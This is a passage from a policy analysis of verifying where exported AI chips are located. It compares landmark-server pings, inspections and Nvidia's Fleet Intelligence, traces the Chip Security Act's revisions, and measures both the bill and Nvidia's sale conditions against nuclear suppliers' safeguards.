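Inventory tools have a different weakness, which is that a company diverting chips has no reason to install them. Data-centre operators already use such software to keep track of their machines, and in December 2025 Nvidia announced a product of this kind, Fleet Intelligence. The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*, a Reuters story, describes it as an optional update that would estimate a chip's location from communication delays with Nvidia's servers. An honest company could use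 such a tool to show that its chips are in place.

A physical inspection can establish things that a ping can't, such as which building a chip is in and whose staff look after it. But inspections are slow and intrusive, and a careless inspector can be fooled, as the alleged dummy servers in the Super Micro case suggest. Avellar and Grunewald propose checking serial numbers as a first screen, then having a working chip sign a message, as it would for a landmark server.

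BIS could also pick serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby American embassy or trade office. If a chip was secretly in Shenzhen, the owner would struggle to meet the deadline. Owners replace some chips anyway. A study of 1,056 data-centre chips found that about 0.45% needed replacing each year.

In September 2026 Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, published *Tracking AI Chips*, the most thorough comparison of methods so far. They assessed whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and found that only pings and physical inspections met all four criteria. Their verdicts mostly agree with Avellar and Grunewald's effectiveness ratings, except on chips sent by post.

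| Method | Effectiveness, according to Avellar and Grunewald | Meets all four criteria, according to CSET |
|---|---|---|
| Pings from landmark servers | High | Yes |
| Physical inspection | High | Yes |
| Sending chips in by post | High | No |
| Video inspection | Medium | No |
| GPS | No rating | No |
| Inventory tools | No rating | No |

In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Feldgoise told Tavenner that every method they rejected fell short on security. Avellar and Grunewald concede that someone could move a serial number to a different chip or send in a replica, and that embassies would need trained staff to notice. They seem to assume in their "high" rating that embassies have those staff, so the two assessments differ less than they appear to.

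To compare costs, the CSET researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios with different assumptions. Physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings did. This is good evidence that pings are the cheaper way to screen a large number of chips, although the result depends on the range of assumptions the researchers chose. Inspections are still needed, because someone has to check in person whether a chip flagged by a ping has been diverted.

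CSET recommends combining the two, with one central system sending the pings and inspectors visiting the sites that produce suspicious results. A single body would know where each chip is supposed to be, even after several resales, and would report any chip that was somewhere else. To avoid conflicts of interest, a third party certified by BIS would run the landmark servers. Avellar and Grunewald would give that job to the chip manufacturers, who know the hardware best but would then be checking on their own customers. CSET also advises BIS to let companies choose their own method at first, and to require a particular one only after a period of testing.

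The CSET researchers call the cost "feasible but non-trivial" and expect the system to generate leads and make smuggling more expensive. But they warn that it has "significant shortcomings", which they think earlier discussion has neglected. Feldgoise said the added expense could deter some smugglers, but that nobody can know how many.

### The dispute over feasibility

In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, opposed the proposed Chip Security Act, which would make location verification a legal requirement. The association called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsors the bill, says Nvidia's staff told him that verification was feasible. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*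 (2026) summarises an MIT Technology Review interview in which Foster recalled their reaction in technical discussions as "yeah, of course we can do this".

Nvidia's conduct makes Foster's account believable, even though he has an interest in the bill, has nothing in writing from Nvidia, and got no public confirmation from the company. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) noted that by May 2025 Nvidia had acknowledged it could develop a system to transmit limited data, including location. The company then built software that works on the same principle as the ping.

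Avellar and Grunewald report a successful prototype on H100 chips, though they call it "rudimentary". Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, cites it in support of the bill. The prototype is strong evidence that an H100 can take part in a timed exchange, but it does not show how often a worldwide network would flag the wrong chips. The Center for AI Safety, which campaigns for the bill, calls location verification "proven technology", which is true of the timing but premature for the system as a whole. The industry association can fairly call the whole system "untested", but there is little support left for calling it "infeasible".

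However, not every controlled chip can take part. According to R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2*, a critical commentary from November 2026, the CSET researchers considered three places to put the signing function. Ordinary software would be the cheapest and least secure. New hardware would be the most secure but would not cover chips already in use. CSET preferred a firmware update, which can reach many existing chips but uses a protected area of the processor, called a trusted execution environment, that some controlled chips lack.

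The R Street commentary objects to that choice on security grounds. Data-centre customers rely on the protected area to keep their data safe, and the commentary argues that opening a communication path to it would defeat its purpose. It also argues that the landmark servers would give hackers a new target. The first argument is overstated, because the protected area already signs messages for outsiders, which is how a cloud customer can tell that a distant chip is genuine. A narrower worry is reasonable, because new firmware on a very large number of expensive chips may contain mistakes, and attackers who disabled the landmark servers could make chips that are where they should be look as if they had gone missing.

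False alarms are probably the most serious practical difficulty. Suppose the operators test 500,000 chips that are all where they should be, and wrongly flag 1% of them:

500,000 × 0.01 = 5,000 false alarms

That is nearly three times the number of end-use checks that BIS completed in fiscal 2025. The comparison overstates the burden, because chips in one data centre share a connection and tend to fail the test together, so one visit might clear thousands of them. Repeated testing should also remove many errors. But nobody has published an error rate for AI chips in the countries that matter most.

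The error rate also determines how BIS can safely respond to a failed check. Some proposals would have the chip slow down or switch off. If a failed check only prompts a phone call, an error wastes a little staff time, but an error that shuts down a hospital's servers does far more harm. The follow-up *Location Verification for AI Chips* would postpone automatic penalties until the system has been thoroughly tested.

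### What a good result leaves open

A ping works only when a chip is switched on and connected, so landmark servers can't reach one in a shipping container or a warehouse. The Super Micro and Hao Global cases both concern chips that allegedly left the declared route before anyone used them. A chip that never comes online where it should would still attract attention eventually, if somebody keeps a register of where each chip ought to be. Some data centres are cut off from outside networks for security and would need inspections instead.

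The check identifies a chip reliably only if the chip's key stays secret. A fast reply shows that the key is nearby, and officials infer that the chip is there too. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute told AI Frontiers that Nvidia's key is on the chip itself and hard to remove. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel say that someone with physical access could extract the key, and propose recognising each chip by small peculiarities of its hardware. They re-identified up to 100% of chips in small-scale tests, which is promising but still far from a system that works on hundreds of thousands of chips.

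A well-funded government would be harder to catch than a trading company. Brass and Aarne do not expect the method to stop every determined and technically skilled opponent. They compare it to a spam filter, which is useful because it stops most careless attempts.

Location also does not show who is using a chip, or for what, so a ping cannot detect remote access from China. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress told AI Frontiers that a ping reveals "nothing about what the customer's doing with the chip". Burga meant this as reassurance about privacy, and it is a fair answer to customers who fear surveillance, but it also means BIS needs other evidence about users. Avellar and Grunewald treat gathering this evidence as separate work, in which exporters investigate who owns their customers and auditors examine how much computing a cloud company supplies to each client. They rate both methods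 as medium in effectiveness, and comparing a customer's declared use with its known line of business as low.

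## The Chip Security Act compared with the nuclear condition

A location check is of little use if a chip's owner can refuse it. At the start of December 2026, no law required buyers of American AI chips to accept one. The Chip Security Act would impose this requirement, and Nvidia has announced a narrower one of its own.

### The bill and its revisions

Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the *Chip Security Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) as S. 1705 on 8 May 2025. A week later Representative Bill Huizenga of Michigan introduced the House version, H.R. 3447, with three fellow Republicans and four Democrats.

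The Senate text covers the advanced chips that BIS already controls, and the computers that contain them. Within 180 days of the bill becoming law, the Secretary of Commerce would have to require "chip security mechanisms that implement location verification" on every such chip before anyone exports it, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country. This would apply whether or not the sale needs a licence, so chips bound for Germany and Malaysia would both need the mechanism.

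Companies with an export licence or other authorisation would also have to report to BIS if they obtained credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user, or had been tampered with. Commerce and the Defense Department would have a year to study further mechanisms, including workload verification (checking what kind of computing a chip is doing) and ways to change how an illegally acquired chip works. Any mechanism the Secretary judged appropriate would become compulsory within another two years.

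Later versions of the bill gave Commerce more time and more choice. The *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025), a proposed replacement text from July 2025, extended the first deadline to one year and counted on-site audits as a security mechanism. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a rewritten bill 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act* page.

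Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the main clauses of the committee's version. Under that version, physical checks count, and Commerce could accept periodic audits of a data centre instead of pings. The committee also narrowed what a check must establish. An undeclared move from Malaysia to Thailand would have been reportable under the 2025 bill, but the March version requires a check to establish only whether a chip has been illegally diverted to a "destination of concern", meaning a country under an American arms embargo or another that Commerce names.

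Under the 2025 bill, an exporter that learned nothing about a chip did not have to file a report. The committee's March version is stricter. If the mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had not been diverted, for example because the chip did not reply, the exporter would have to report it after a reasonable time for repairs.

In June 2026 Huizenga offered another version as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Under the *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (U.S. Congress, 2026), Commerce's final rule "may include" the reporting requirement but does not have to. Commerce would have 210 days to recommend mechanisms to Congress, 270 days to propose regulations and a year to finish them. It could vary the requirements by region and by company. The amendment drops workload verification from the list of things to study. It does not direct Commerce to require hardware changes or a kill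 switch, which could disable a chip remotely, but it does not clearly forbid them.

If a law on these terms took effect at the end of December 2026, the first compulsory checks might not begin until December 2027. Improved mechanisms could take until the end of 2030, because Commerce would have two years to assess them and two more to require them. Rehman objects to these delays but points out that Commerce could act sooner.

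In early December, the Chip Security Act was close to passing but not yet law. Negotiators had agreed to include it in the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century, but they had not released the text, so the public could not see which version Congress would vote on. Reports differ on whether the act was already part of the defence bill, but both are consistent with this account. *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026) quotes Politico's description of the chip bills as measures that lawmakers "want included". A day later, on 4 December, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include them, and that Scott's approval was the last one needed.

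### Nvidia's condition of sale

On 30 November 2026, the day before House members questioned Huang, Nvidia said it would require non-US "neoclouds", companies that buy its chips and rent out the computing, to use Fleet Intelligence. Nvidia had introduced the tool a year earlier as optional. According to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026), it verifies the identity and location of Nvidia products for audits by BIS.

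Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool is free (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*), but Nvidia gave no date for the requirement to begin. *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (Voltgrid News, 2026) cites a CSET estimate of location accuracy of about 20 miles at best. That is too coarse to distinguish neighbouring data centres in Johor.

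Making the tool compulsory fixes the main weakness of an optional one, but the requirement covers only neoclouds. The Southeast Asian company in the Super Micro case, which allegedly bought Super Micro's servers while posing as their user, might not count as one. The requirement also excludes American cloud companies with data centres abroad and chips from Nvidia's competitors.

Nvidia can impose terms like these because its chips are scarce. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that neoclouds must name their customers before Nvidia allocates any chips, and that Nvidia can take chips back if a data centre runs late. A company that needs more chips next year has good reason to cooperate. However, Nvidia set these terms itself and can relax them at any time. It also has a conflict of interest, because it is policing the customers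 who provide its revenue. The plan for BIS audits and a new compliance chief who reports to the board as well as to Huang may reduce that conflict.

### How the bill and Nvidia's requirement compare with the nuclear rule

The table applies the five elements of the nuclear condition to the June 2026 text of the bill and to Nvidia's requirement.

| Element | Nuclear suppliers' rule | Chip Security Act, June 2026 text | Nvidia's requirement |
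|---|---|---|---|
| Who accepts in advance | The buyer's government | Companies only | The cloud provider |
| What is covered | All nuclear material in the state's peaceful activities | Exported AI chips for data centres | Nvidia products held by non-US neoclouds |
| Who verifies | The IAEA | Whoever Commerce accepts, possibly the chips' own operator | Nvidia's software, with BIS audits |
| Resale | The next buyer gives the same assurances | The requirement applies again | Unclear |
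| After a breach | Suppliers meet and may suspend sales | Penalties for companies, and possibly a duty to report | Unclear |

The buyer's government has no role in either chip scheme. Commerce could act without negotiating a treaty with Malaysia, but Malaysia would have made no commitments. The June text addresses possible friction with host governments by requiring Commerce to explain how the rules would work in countries that restrict data transfers. Iran breaks an agreement it signed when it withholds reports about its nuclear material, and the IAEA Board can respond, but a government that blocked messages from a landmark server would not be breaking any such agreement.

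The Chip Security Act would cover much less than full-scope safeguards do, but it also has a narrower purpose. Nuclear suppliers want to know whether the buyer's country could be making a bomb, whereas Congress mainly wants to know whether chips sold to other countries have ended up in China. Checks on the exported chips can show that. They would not be enough if the United States wanted to limit what the buyer's country does with AI, because its government could use tracked American chips for permitted work and untracked chips from another supplier for the rest. Critics of the Indian exemption feared the same kind of substitution with uranium.

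The bill is weakest on independent verification. One mechanism it accepts is a periodic statement from a company with American headquarters that all its chips are accounted for. The company has to show that it keeps secure control of the chips, including their repair and disposal, but it could still be vouching for its own data centre. Commerce could verify where exported chips are and record their locations and users, but it would not have to do either. CSET's proposal for an independent body to run the landmark servers would come closer to the nuclear model, and Commerce could adopt it under the bill.

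The bill is arguably stronger than the nuclear guidelines on resale. Paragraph 9 of the guidelines depends on a chain of promises from one buyer to the next, whereas the bill's requirement would apply again whenever someone re-exported a chip or transferred it within a country. But the nuclear assurances also cover what a buyer makes with supplied equipment, such as plutonium from an imported reactor. The nearest equivalent for a chip is an AI model trained on it, and the bill places no conditions on such models.

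The bill would also have more legal force against companies than the guidelines have against anyone. Breaking its rules would violate the main American export control law, which provides for fines and prison sentences. Governments that tolerate diversion would face no automatic consequence, although BIS has already threatened new licence requirements for them.

Exceptions would be easier to make than under the nuclear rule. Every member of the NSG had to consent to India's exemption. The June text would let the Secretary of Commerce waive any of the chip requirements after consulting three other departments and giving Congress 30 days' notice. The Secretary would first have to find that the requirements unduly burden American competitiveness and conflict with national security, and that other export control powers have not dealt with competition from foreign chips outside the scheme.

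### Whether one supplier country is enough

No single country dominated the nuclear trade, so a buyer that rejected one supplier's conditions could sometimes find another supplier. This is why the exporters needed a group. For example, India's Tarapur plant could no longer count on American fuel after the United States began to demand full-scope safeguards in 1978. France supplied the plant's fuel from the early 1980s, under an arrangement that the United States accepted.

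Buyers of the most advanced AI chips have fewer alternative suppliers than buyers of nuclear technology. American companies design most of these chips, and the United States applies its export rules to them even when TSMC makes them in Taiwan. To track its own exports, the United States probably doesn't need a suppliers' group for now. It can also change its chip rules on its own, whereas changes to the Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines need the agreement of all 48 member governments.

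The waiver shows that the bill's drafters doubt whether this advantage will last. If buyers could get comparable chips without a location check, American companies would lose sales and Washington would learn little from the check about where the world's computing power is. The July 2025 draft addressed that problem more forcefully by authorising Commerce to extend American rules to more foreign-made chips and allowing a waiver only if that failed.

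The United States already depends on other governments for the machines that make chips. China needs such machines to make competitive chips in quantity, so American dominance in chips depends partly on decisions by the Dutch and Japanese governments. The MATCH Act, another bill headed for the defence package, would restrict sales and servicing of equipment from the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron. According to Faisal, it gives partner countries 150 days to align their controls. The act would bring suppliers' policies together, as the NSG does, but under a deadline set by Washington.

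A group could also make inspection more acceptable to buyers. A government that would not let American officials into its data centres might admit an international body whose rules it had helped to write. The United States can't offer such a body alone, however large its share of the market.

### Proposals for nuclear-style control of AI

Some proposals borrow much more from the nuclear system than the bill does. *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI, suggested that the most powerful AI projects would eventually need an international authority like the IAEA that could inspect systems and require audits. It said that tracking computing power and energy use could help. The proposal depends on such projects being too large to hide and on their host governments agreeing to inspection.

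*Chips for Peace* (2024), by the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe, proposed something closer to the suppliers' bargain. The name refers to Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 proposal to share civilian nuclear technology under international control. In O'Keefe's plan, the United States and its allies would regulate their own AI developers, share the benefits of AI with other countries, and use their control of the chip supply to stop outsiders from undercutting them. The plan requires the allies to keep that control and to offer other countries enough that they want to take part.

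In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued against non-proliferation policies for AI. They pointed out that the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, and that better algorithms and cheaper hardware keep lowering the cost of building them. They concluded that governments should prepare society to withstand misuse, because attempts to restrict access are hard to enforce and leave society fragile when they fail.

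They are right that falling costs distinguish AI from the nuclear case. The IAEA can keep its significant quantity of plutonium at 8 kg for decades because the physics of a bomb does not change, whereas the number of chips needed for a given AI capability keeps falling. This is a strong objection to any scheme meant to keep a particular capability out of reach permanently, but a weaker one to the Chip Security Act, which is meant to help enforce limits on the supply of chips to China. Those limits can still slow a rival that wants to build the largest systems, even if older capabilities become cheap.

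Rehman, a blogger who admits to having no legal experience, argues that the bill's "periodic" audits have to be random or at very short notice, as some nuclear inspections are, because otherwise a company can move the evidence before the auditors arrive. The alleged sticker-swapping in the Super Micro case supports this, since it depended on knowing when the inspectors would come. The bill would allow surprise audits, so Commerce could provide for them in its regulations. Rehman also wants the record of chip locations to be compulsory, partly because inspectors could use it to verify a future AI treaty.

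### Objections about security, trust and markets

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that location checks could make American chips less secure and expose allied countries that depend on them. Later versions of the bill partly address this concern. A data centre that relied on audits would need no new function on its chips, and the June text does not direct Commerce to require anything that would "meaningfully undermine" a chip's cybersecurity. But that text explicitly requires an analysis of new vulnerabilities only for later improvements. Commerce would do better to complete that analysis before requiring the first mechanism.

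Foreign customers may also distrust a chip that reports to an American server. Nvidia's decision to impose location checks suggests it does not expect to lose many customers, although it acted under heavy political pressure and when demand exceeded supply. Buyers who accept the checks now may be less willing once they have a choice.

Chinese officials have already objected. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a weaker chip designed for the Chinese market, and cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. A year later, Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that Beijing opposed adding the three chip bills to the defence bill.

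Supporters can reply that the policy is meant to keep the best chips out of China, so lost Chinese sales are no argument against it. The commercial cost in China is also limited for now. Nvidia has stopped selling licensed H200s and has told investors to expect no revenue from China, according to Faisal, although it still earned $2.4 billion there last quarter from less advanced chips. The greater commercial risk is that buyers in other countries will come to share China's suspicion.

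Supporters also argue that verification would allow more exports. The 2025 bill's opening section suggests that better detection of smuggling could bring "streamlined and larger shipments" to more international partners. This is plausible, since officials who can check where chips are have less reason to refuse a sale. But that section has no legal force, and under the June text Commerce would only recommend possible changes to the export rules, so a buyer could accept every check and still be refused a licence. Larger shipments would also give Chinese companies more computing power to rent abroad, and location checks would not detect the renting.
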